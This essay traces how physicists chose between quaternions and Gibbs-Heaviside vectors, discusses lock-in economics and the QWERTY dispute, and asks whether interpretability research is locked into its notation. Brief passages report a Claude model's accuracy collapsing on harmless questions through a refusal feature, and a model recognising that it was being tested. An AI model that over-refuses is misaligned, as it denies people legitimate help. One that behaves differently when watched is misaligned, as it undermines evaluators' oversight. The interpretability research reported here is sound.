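*A History of Vector Analysis* (Crowe, 2002) describes how physicists came to separate the two parts of the quaternion product. Hamilton's main follower, the Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, wrote an 1867 textbook that applied quaternions to physics and often used only one part of the product at a time. James Clerk Maxwell's 1873 treatise on electricity gave many results in quaternion form alongside the usual coordinates. After reading Maxwell, Josiah Willard Gibbs at Yale and the English electrical theorist Oliver Heaviside independently kept the two parts and dropped the quaternion that joined them.

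Gibbs later wrote that combining the parts did not help with the geometry he wanted to do. Heaviside found quaternions very inconvenient for electrical theory and mocked the rule that the square of a vector is negative. For example, an object with a mass of 2 and a velocity of $3i$ has $v^2=-9$, so the formula for its kinetic energy, $\tfrac12mv^2$, gives −9 instead of 9 unless one adds a minus sign.

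### The argument of the 1890s

In 1890 a furious Tait called Gibbs's system "a sort of hermaphrodite monster" made from the notations of Hamilton and of Hermann Grassmann, a German schoolteacher. Crowe counts 38 publications on the dispute over the next four years, by 12 scientists in 8 journals. Gibbs replied to Tait that there was "a deeper question of notions underlying that of notations", meaning that the two sides disagreed about which ideas a physicist needed as well as how to write them.

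The defenders of quaternions had good mathematical arguments. One can divide by a quaternion, so someone who knows the first vector, $i+2j$, and the full product, $-11-2k$, can recover the second:

$$\frac{-(i+2j)}{5}\,(-11-2k)=3i+4j$$

The dot product alone doesn't allow this, because many other vectors, such as $11i$, also have a dot product of 11 with $i+2j$. The cross product doesn't allow it either, and its result depends on where the brackets go. For example, $i\times(i\times j)=-j$, but $(i\times i)\times j=0$. With quaternions, both ways of bracketing give $-j$.

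Gibbs and Heaviside could answer that physicists rarely needed to divide by a vector but constantly needed the scalar and vector products separately. Tait's textbook was good evidence for this. Crowe compares it with Gibbs's and finds many of the same equations with the symbols changed. For example, Tait wrote $V\alpha\beta=-V\beta\alpha$, with $V$ for the vector part, and Gibbs wrote $\alpha\times\beta=-\beta\times\alpha$.

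### How the textbooks decided it

Crowe concludes that the Gibbs and Heaviside system had won by 1910, citing eleven major publications that presented it from 1894 onwards. The first three chapters of August Föppl's German textbook on electricity, for instance, covered Heaviside's vectors, and the book reached a sixteenth edition in 1957. Edwin Bidwell Wilson, who had learned quaternions at Harvard and took Gibbs's course at Yale reluctantly, wrote the first book in English devoted entirely to the new system.

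Crowe thinks Heaviside's writings did more than Gibbs's to establish the system, because they tied it to electrical theory, which was growing quickly. That connection also makes the textbook evidence harder to interpret, since a student who bought Föppl's book may have wanted to learn about electricity and learned vectors only because the book used them. The number of editions shows how the notation spread, but not whether it would have beaten quaternions on its merits.

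Grassmann's experience suggests that merit wasn't enough for a formalism to be adopted. His 1844 book contained much of modern vector analysis, and Gibbs later found that his own methods were nearly identical to Grassmann's. But Grassmann presented these methods as part of a much more general theory, with up to sixteen kinds of product and long philosophical discussions. The book's only review was one Grassmann wrote himself, and in 1864 about 600 copies were discarded as waste paper. Gibbs and Heaviside offered a simpler version of vector analysis to people who already wanted to understand Maxwell.

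### What vector analysis left out

The cross product is written as an ordinary vector but doesn't always behave like one, which is easy to miss in everyday use. The cross product of $i$ and $j$ is $k$, and the cross product of $-i$ and $-j$ is also $k$, although an ordinary vector would reverse when $i$ and $j$ do. Magnetic fields behave like cross products and electric fields behave like ordinary vectors. Vector analysis draws both as arrows, so physicists have to remember the difference.

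The cross product also depends on having exactly three dimensions. Two vectors that aren't parallel define a plane, and in three dimensions only one line is perpendicular to it, so an arrow along that line can stand for the plane. In two dimensions no line is perpendicular to the plane, and in four dimensions more than one line is. The number of planes also grows faster than the number of axes, because a space with $n$ axes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of axes and each pair defines a plane. Three axes give 3 planes, which a vector's three entries can describe, but four axes give 6 planes, too many for a vector's four entries.

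Grassmann's alternative, now called the wedge product, avoids both problems. It represents the parallelogram itself, with its area and the direction in which one goes around it. In the 1870s the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford drew on both Grassmann's and Hamilton's systems, and his work led to a product that contains the dot and the wedge:

$$ab=a\cdot b+a\wedge b$$

For the two vectors in the earlier example, this gives 11 plus an area of −2 in the plane of $i$ and $j$. Squares of vectors are positive, as Heaviside wanted, and one can still divide by a vector, as Tait wanted.

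The physicist David Hestenes began promoting a version of this, called geometric algebra, in the 1960s. *Oersted Medal Lecture 2002* (Hestenes, 2002) argues that physicists' assortment of mathematical tools fragments their knowledge, and that these tools profoundly shape what students and scientists learn. In an interview with Physics Forums, Hestenes says that geometric algebra combines Maxwell's four equations of electromagnetism into a single equation, which splits back into the usual four when physicists choose a point of view.

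Physicists found ways to work outside three dimensions. *A unified mathematical language for physics and engineering in the 21st century* lists several systems that people created as they needed them, including tensors and differential forms. Choosing Gibbs's vectors therefore probably created extra work in learning and translation more than it prevented discoveries. It is hard to say how much extra work it created.

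One commenter on *a casual intro to geometric algebra*, a LessWrong post, agrees with supporters of geometric algebra that the wedge product should replace the cross product almost everywhere in physics, but thinks they oversell the system. The commenter also thinks that adding a number to an area, as Clifford's product does, sometimes causes more confusion than it removes. Gibbs made much the same complaint about quaternions.

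### Quaternions return for rotations

Quaternions themselves came back when programmers needed to rotate objects in computer graphics and navigation. To turn a vector $v$ by an angle $\theta$ about an axis $n$ of length 1, one calculates

$$v'=q\,v\,q^{-1},\qquad q=\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}+n\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}$$

Turning $i$ by 90 degrees about $k$ should give $j$, and it does:

$$\frac{1+k}{\sqrt2}\;i\;\frac{1-k}{\sqrt2}=\frac{(i+j)(1-k)}{2}=\frac{i+j+j-i}{2}=j$$

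A program combines two rotations by multiplying their quaternions. A quaternion has four numbers, while the matrix for the same rotation has nine. Rounding errors build up over thousands of steps, and the program can correct them in a quaternion by rescaling it to length 1, which is simpler than repairing a matrix.

This calculation needs the full quaternion product, which Gibbs and Heaviside dropped. They had good reasons to drop it for electrical theory, but those reasons don't apply to a flight simulator. Quaternions were still usable after their long period out of fashion because Hamilton's 1843 rules were still in print and still worked.

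### What the two switches have in common

Britain's adoption of Leibniz's calculus notation and the adoption of Gibbs's vector system each took about three decades. Woodhouse recommended Leibniz's notation in 1803, and Rouse Ball says the new methods were in general use throughout Britain by 1830. Gibbs printed the first half of his system in 1881, and Crowe thinks it had prevailed by 1910.

Teaching seems to have done more than argument to spread new notation. Peacock's examinations reached students who might never have read a research paper about notation, and Wilson switched from quaternions to vectors by taking a course. Crowe does credit the debate of the 1890s with making scientists aware that rival systems existed. Personal teaching was also important for Feynman diagrams, but textbooks played a larger role in spreading calculus and vector notation.

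The Cambridge reformers could make students switch notation because they set the examinations. Nobody could impose vector notation that way, so it spread one course and one book at a time, and each new book gave students more reason to learn it. Interpretability is closer to the vector case because it has no common examination. Someone who wanted to replace the residual stream notation would have to persuade the people who write the courses and the software.

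These two cases can't show how often a field gives up an inferior notation, since they are well known partly because people fought over them and one side won. If a community had kept a poor notation without noticing a better one, historians would have had much less to study, with no student society and no hostile exchanges in the journals. Grassmann's system nearly disappeared in this way, and we know about it largely because others later reinvented parts of it.

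## Whether interpretability is locked in to its early notation

Nobody can make interpretability researchers switch notation, so they might keep a poor one because everyone else uses it. Economists call this lock-in, when people stay with an early choice because switching is hard, even though a better one is available. They have argued since the 1980s about how often it happens, and much of the argument has been about typewriter keyboards.

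### How an early lead can settle a competition

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gave the standard model of lock-in. People choose one at a time between two technologies, and each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Each person weighs a private preference against the number of earlier adopters (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*).

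Suppose one group values A at 10 and B at 8, another group values A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. If $n_A$ people have already chosen A and $n_B$ have chosen B, someone in the first group will pick B when

$$8+0.1\,n_B>10+0.1\,n_A,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n_B-n_A>20$$

Once either technology, A or B, leads by more than 20 users, both groups choose it and its lead can only grow. If the two groups are equally large and people arrive in random order, one technology wins after a little over 400 adopters on average. Each starts with an even chance of winning, but if A gets 7 users ahead, its chance rises to about two in three.

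The two technologies in this example are equally good overall, so it doesn't matter much which one wins. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes how a worse one can win. Suppose everyone values A at 10 and B at 8, but each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of A or 0.3 to the value of B. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever picks B. After 100 people have chosen A, the next person gets 20 from A and only 8 from B. If those 100 people had all chosen B, the next person would get 38 from B.

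A notation plausibly becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because familiar symbols come with more readers, courses and software. But the economist W. Brian Arthur thought lock-in most often happens in a simpler way, when people adopt a technology that suits the conditions of the time and build too much around it to switch easily once conditions change. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. The residual stream could become another example, now that some companies have dropped the plain running sum of layer outputs from their models.

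### The argument over QWERTY

The inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming, which led to the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Over the next decade, manufacturers found mechanisms that didn't need the layout, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on it.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) attributes QWERTY's persistence to the rise of touch typing. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily retrain, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David called QWERTY "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments in the 1940s, in which switching to August Dvorak's keyboard repaid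 the cost of retraining within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis replied that they had found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's keyboard. *Typing Errors* (1996), their article in Reason magazine, examines the Navy study, in which 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak keyboards became 75% faster, while 18 who got more practice on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Using the average of the first four tests instead of the first test cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and had reportedly run the experiment himself.

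In a government study from the 1950s, by contrast, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on a Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. With further practice, they improved more slowly than ten equally skilled typists who practised on QWERTY.

This is good evidence against the claim that retraining pays for itself in ten days. It's weaker evidence that QWERTY is as good as any other layout, because the study was small and everyone in it had learned QWERTY first. Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that rival keyboards would have succeeded if they had been much better, but this assumes that better products usually succeed in markets, which is the point in dispute.

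Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites an experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up small laboratory markets to test whether people would stay with an inferior product. They found no cases of this. However, an experimenter can make the better product easy to recognize, and researchers rarely find it that easy to tell which notation is better.

In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) found strong support for David's arguments about QWERTY's origins and evolution. But in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) say that David's article left many people with two important misconceptions.

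### Testing three conventions for lock-in

Even if QWERTY is a bad example, the dispute over it produced a useful distinction. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis point out that an early choice can last without doing harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life because they once happened to do so, or can turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. They count a lasting choice as a real failure only if people could have recognized a better option and had a feasible way to get it.

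This suggests that a notation is harmfully locked in when a better alternative exists, researchers know about it, and they don't use it because each would lose by switching alone, even though everyone would gain by switching together. The A users are in this position, since they would get 8 from B on their own but 38 if everyone moved. If the field as a whole would lose more than it gained by switching, keeping the existing notation would be sensible.

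For ordinary transformers, it's hard to name a better alternative to the residual stream. RASP and the particle view are suited to different questions, and researchers who split up a model's weights still describe attention in terms of QK and OV circuits. Models with several streams are a better place to look for lock-in, because a single running sum describes them badly. But researchers adapted their methods to such models about three months after DeepSeek's paper, so switching can't have been very hard.

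Typewriter makers adapted their machines to typists, but AI companies don't design their models to suit interpretability researchers. Researchers who want to study the newest models have to describe whatever the companies build, which makes an outdated notation harder to keep.

A notation is also much easier to convert than a railway. *Path Dependence* notes that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it. Trains can't simply run onto track of another gauge, but someone who prefers row vectors can rewrite a column-vector formula with one rule, $(Wx)^\top=x^\top W^\top$.

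The convention of treating features as directions comes closer to passing the test for lock-in. Mistral 7B represents the months in a circle, which a small subspace describes better than a dozen separate directions do. Researchers have known about such circles since 2024, but many of their tools still give each feature one direction. Changing that would mean retraining sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and rebuilding the websites and software that display their features. Even without that work, researchers would have a reason to keep single directions, because the tool that uses subspaces reconstructs a model's activations less accurately overall.

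An October 2026 update by Anthropic gives a small example of pressure to stay compatible. It describes an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses one averaged linear map per layer. The researchers sorted each layer's activations into clusters, fitted a separate map to each cluster, and then combined these into one map per layer so that people could use the new lens wherever they had used the old one. They may not have lost much by combining the maps, because the weights they used mostly served to discard clusters that gave poor results.

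Researchers may also have given up too early on studying individual neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are easier to describe and predict than most people thought. According to the paper, the belief that neurons were too complex and mixed led much of the field to study learned features instead, which made interpretability harder. If the paper is right, researchers spent years on more complicated tools than they needed. But they avoided neurons because they thought neurons were the worse option, so by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard this would be an honest mistake rather than lock-in. It would look more like lock-in if the investment in learned features had discouraged people from testing neurons again.

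**Circuits.** The field isn't locked in to its early definition of a circuit, because most researchers who study language models already use other definitions. It could still be locked in to the narrower habit of replacing activations with zeros. This method has given misleading results in tests on small models with known mechanisms, and researchers have several alternatives. But someone who switches can no longer compare their circuit's score directly with older ones. That would be a reason to keep using zeros, though nobody seems to have measured how many people do so for that reason.

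So none of the three conventions clearly passes the test. The doubt is usually about whether a better alternative exists, which is hard to judge because few people have worked on the alternatives. In the example where B gains more from each adopter, B looks worse than A until at least seven people have chosen it. A formalism that only a few people use might look worse than the residual stream for the same reason.

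### What changed when the field changed direction

Interpretability researchers have changed direction about once a year, which suggests that they are not badly stuck with their early notation. If they were, one would expect them to keep asking the same questions in the same way.

| Year | Change | What researchers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | From neurons to directions | The residual stream |
| 2023 | From looking for single directions to learning long lists of them with SAEs | One direction per feature |
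| 2025 | From lists of features to attribution graphs | Features, virtual weights and frozen attention patterns |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind turned from reverse-engineering to practical problems | Directions in activation space |
| 2026 | Anthropic turned from complete explanation to nearer-term safety work | Activations, partly translated into sentences |
| 2026 | Tigges and colleagues returned to neurons | The residual stream |

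Evidence seems to have driven the early changes more than habit did. In June 2022, six months after the framework, Anthropic's team was still trying to make neurons easier to understand by changing their activation function, according to the publication list on its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The team then built toy models to study why neurons respond to unrelated concepts, which gave researchers a reason to look for directions that don't line up with neurons.

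The newer tools also fit neatly into the old algebra. In the framework, the score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$. If one writes each vector as a sum of features, $x\approx\sum_a f_a d_a$, the score becomes

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j\approx\sum_{a,b}f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\;d_a^\top W_{QK}\,d_b$$

where $f_a(i)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$. Each pair of features now makes its own contribution. For example, if one feature has strength 2 at position $i$, another has strength 3 at position $j$, and $d_a^\top W_{QK}\,d_b$ is −0.5, the pair lowers the score by 3. That cuts the attention weight on $j$ to about 5% of its previous size relative to the other positions.

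In November 2025, Anthropic researchers used this approach to explain a failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly, but when they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that harm-detection features on the key side interacted with a refusal feature on the query side and lowered the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

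The 2021 algebra had no list of features to put into this formula, and an SAE alone would not have shown how the features affect attention. The new method therefore depends on the old notation. A year later, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaced all of GPT-2's attention and MLP layers with learned features, using separate tools for the query-key circuit, the value circuit and the MLP layers. People therefore still use the framework's way of dividing up an attention head when they design new tools.

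Google DeepMind's change of direction was mostly about goals. Earlier in 2025, its interpretability team had reported that SAEs did worse on practical tasks than simpler methods such as linear probes, and had made SAEs a lower priority. The team kept the idea behind SAEs, since a linear probe also looks for a direction in activation space. Neel Nanda began *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's new approach, with Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers had reduced this awareness by pushing the model's activations away from certain directions.

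One part of DeepMind's plan could even strengthen old habits. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team now chooses problems partly by its comparative advantage. People who have spent years learning to work with activations will probably have an advantage on problems that involve them. Choosing those problems is sensible, but it means that earlier training affects what they study next, much as a typist's training affected which machine an office bought.

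Anthropic's change goes further. Lindsey describes the old agenda as splitting a network into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. The team now also studies models at other levels of abstraction, and often starts by asking what a model was "thinking" when it did something wrong. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. As notation, a sentence such as "the model suspects a test" is much easier to read than a sum of directions, but researchers can't multiply it by a weight matrix to calculate its effect on the next layer.

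Most of these moves changed the methods and goals but kept the notation. The main exception is Anthropic's translation into text. That exception is evidence against strong lock-in, because the team that introduced the notation was willing to work without much of it when something else seemed more useful. Whether researchers could do without the residual stream has been tested less. All of these methods still start from activations, which would be much harder to give up than SAEs.

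### Whether the field has a paradigm

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that a mature science has a paradigm, a shared framework from which researchers learn which problems matter and what a good solution looks like. Without one, people collect facts but struggle to agree on what they show. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether their field has a paradigm yet.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) is the best candidate for a paradigm in interpretability. Its algebra is exact, it covers a wide range of transformers, and other researchers have built on it for five years. It has also made failures easier to notice, such as the unusually large coordinates in the residual stream, and Kuhn considered this one of the main benefits of a paradigm.

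The main objection is that the framework describes a model at too low a level. Someone could know every matrix product in a language model and still not know whether it has goals. The idea of features as directions is closer to the level people care about, but it's harder to test, because a search that finds no direction for a concept could have failed for several reasons. Researchers also don't agree on what a feature is.

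*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, gives weak support to both sides. People from more than a dozen organizations agreed on a list of open problems, which would be difficult without a common framework. But the list still includes the question of how to divide a network into parts, and it's hard to say that a field has a paradigm when its members haven't settled on its basic objects.

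My reading of this would be that the framework works as a paradigm for attention heads but not for interpretability as a whole.

### One standard or several formalisms

The case for standardizing early is that researchers waste effort when they can't compare results. Two studies can report different circuits for the same behaviour just because they replaced activations in different ways, and students have to transpose matrices when they move from one text to another. Developers would also find it easier to build tools for one set of conventions than for several.

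The argument against standardizing early is that the field would be choosing when it knows least. If it had standardized the definition of a feature in 2022, the definition would probably have given every feature a single direction, and reviewers might then have treated the circular features that researchers found in 2024 as errors. Programmers could adopt quaternions for computer graphics because Hamilton's rules were still in print, but a formalism that nobody developed can't be revived.

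These arguments apply to different choices. In Arthur's 1983 paper, cars arrive on an island where people can drive on either side of the road. Both sides are equally good, so the drivers only need to agree on one. The choice between row and column vectors is similar, and so is the choice of names for access points in software. The field could standardize both now without losing any ideas. Definitions of a feature or a circuit are different because each includes a guess about how networks work, which could be wrong.

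For choices of that second sort, Arthur suggested that a central authority could pay people to explore promising but less popular options. He warned that small subsidies might achieve nothing, while large ones might push everyone to the other option. Liebowitz and Margolis would ask how the authority could know which options are promising. They expect entrepreneurs to break a bad standard, for example by selling training courses, because they can profit from it. This works less well for notation, because nobody owns a notation and its inventor gets mostly citations.

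Research funders could pay a few groups to apply parameter decomposition or singular learning theory to the same models that other teams study with SAEs, without first deciding which formalism is best. They could continue the funding past the early stage, when a new formalism has few users and little software.
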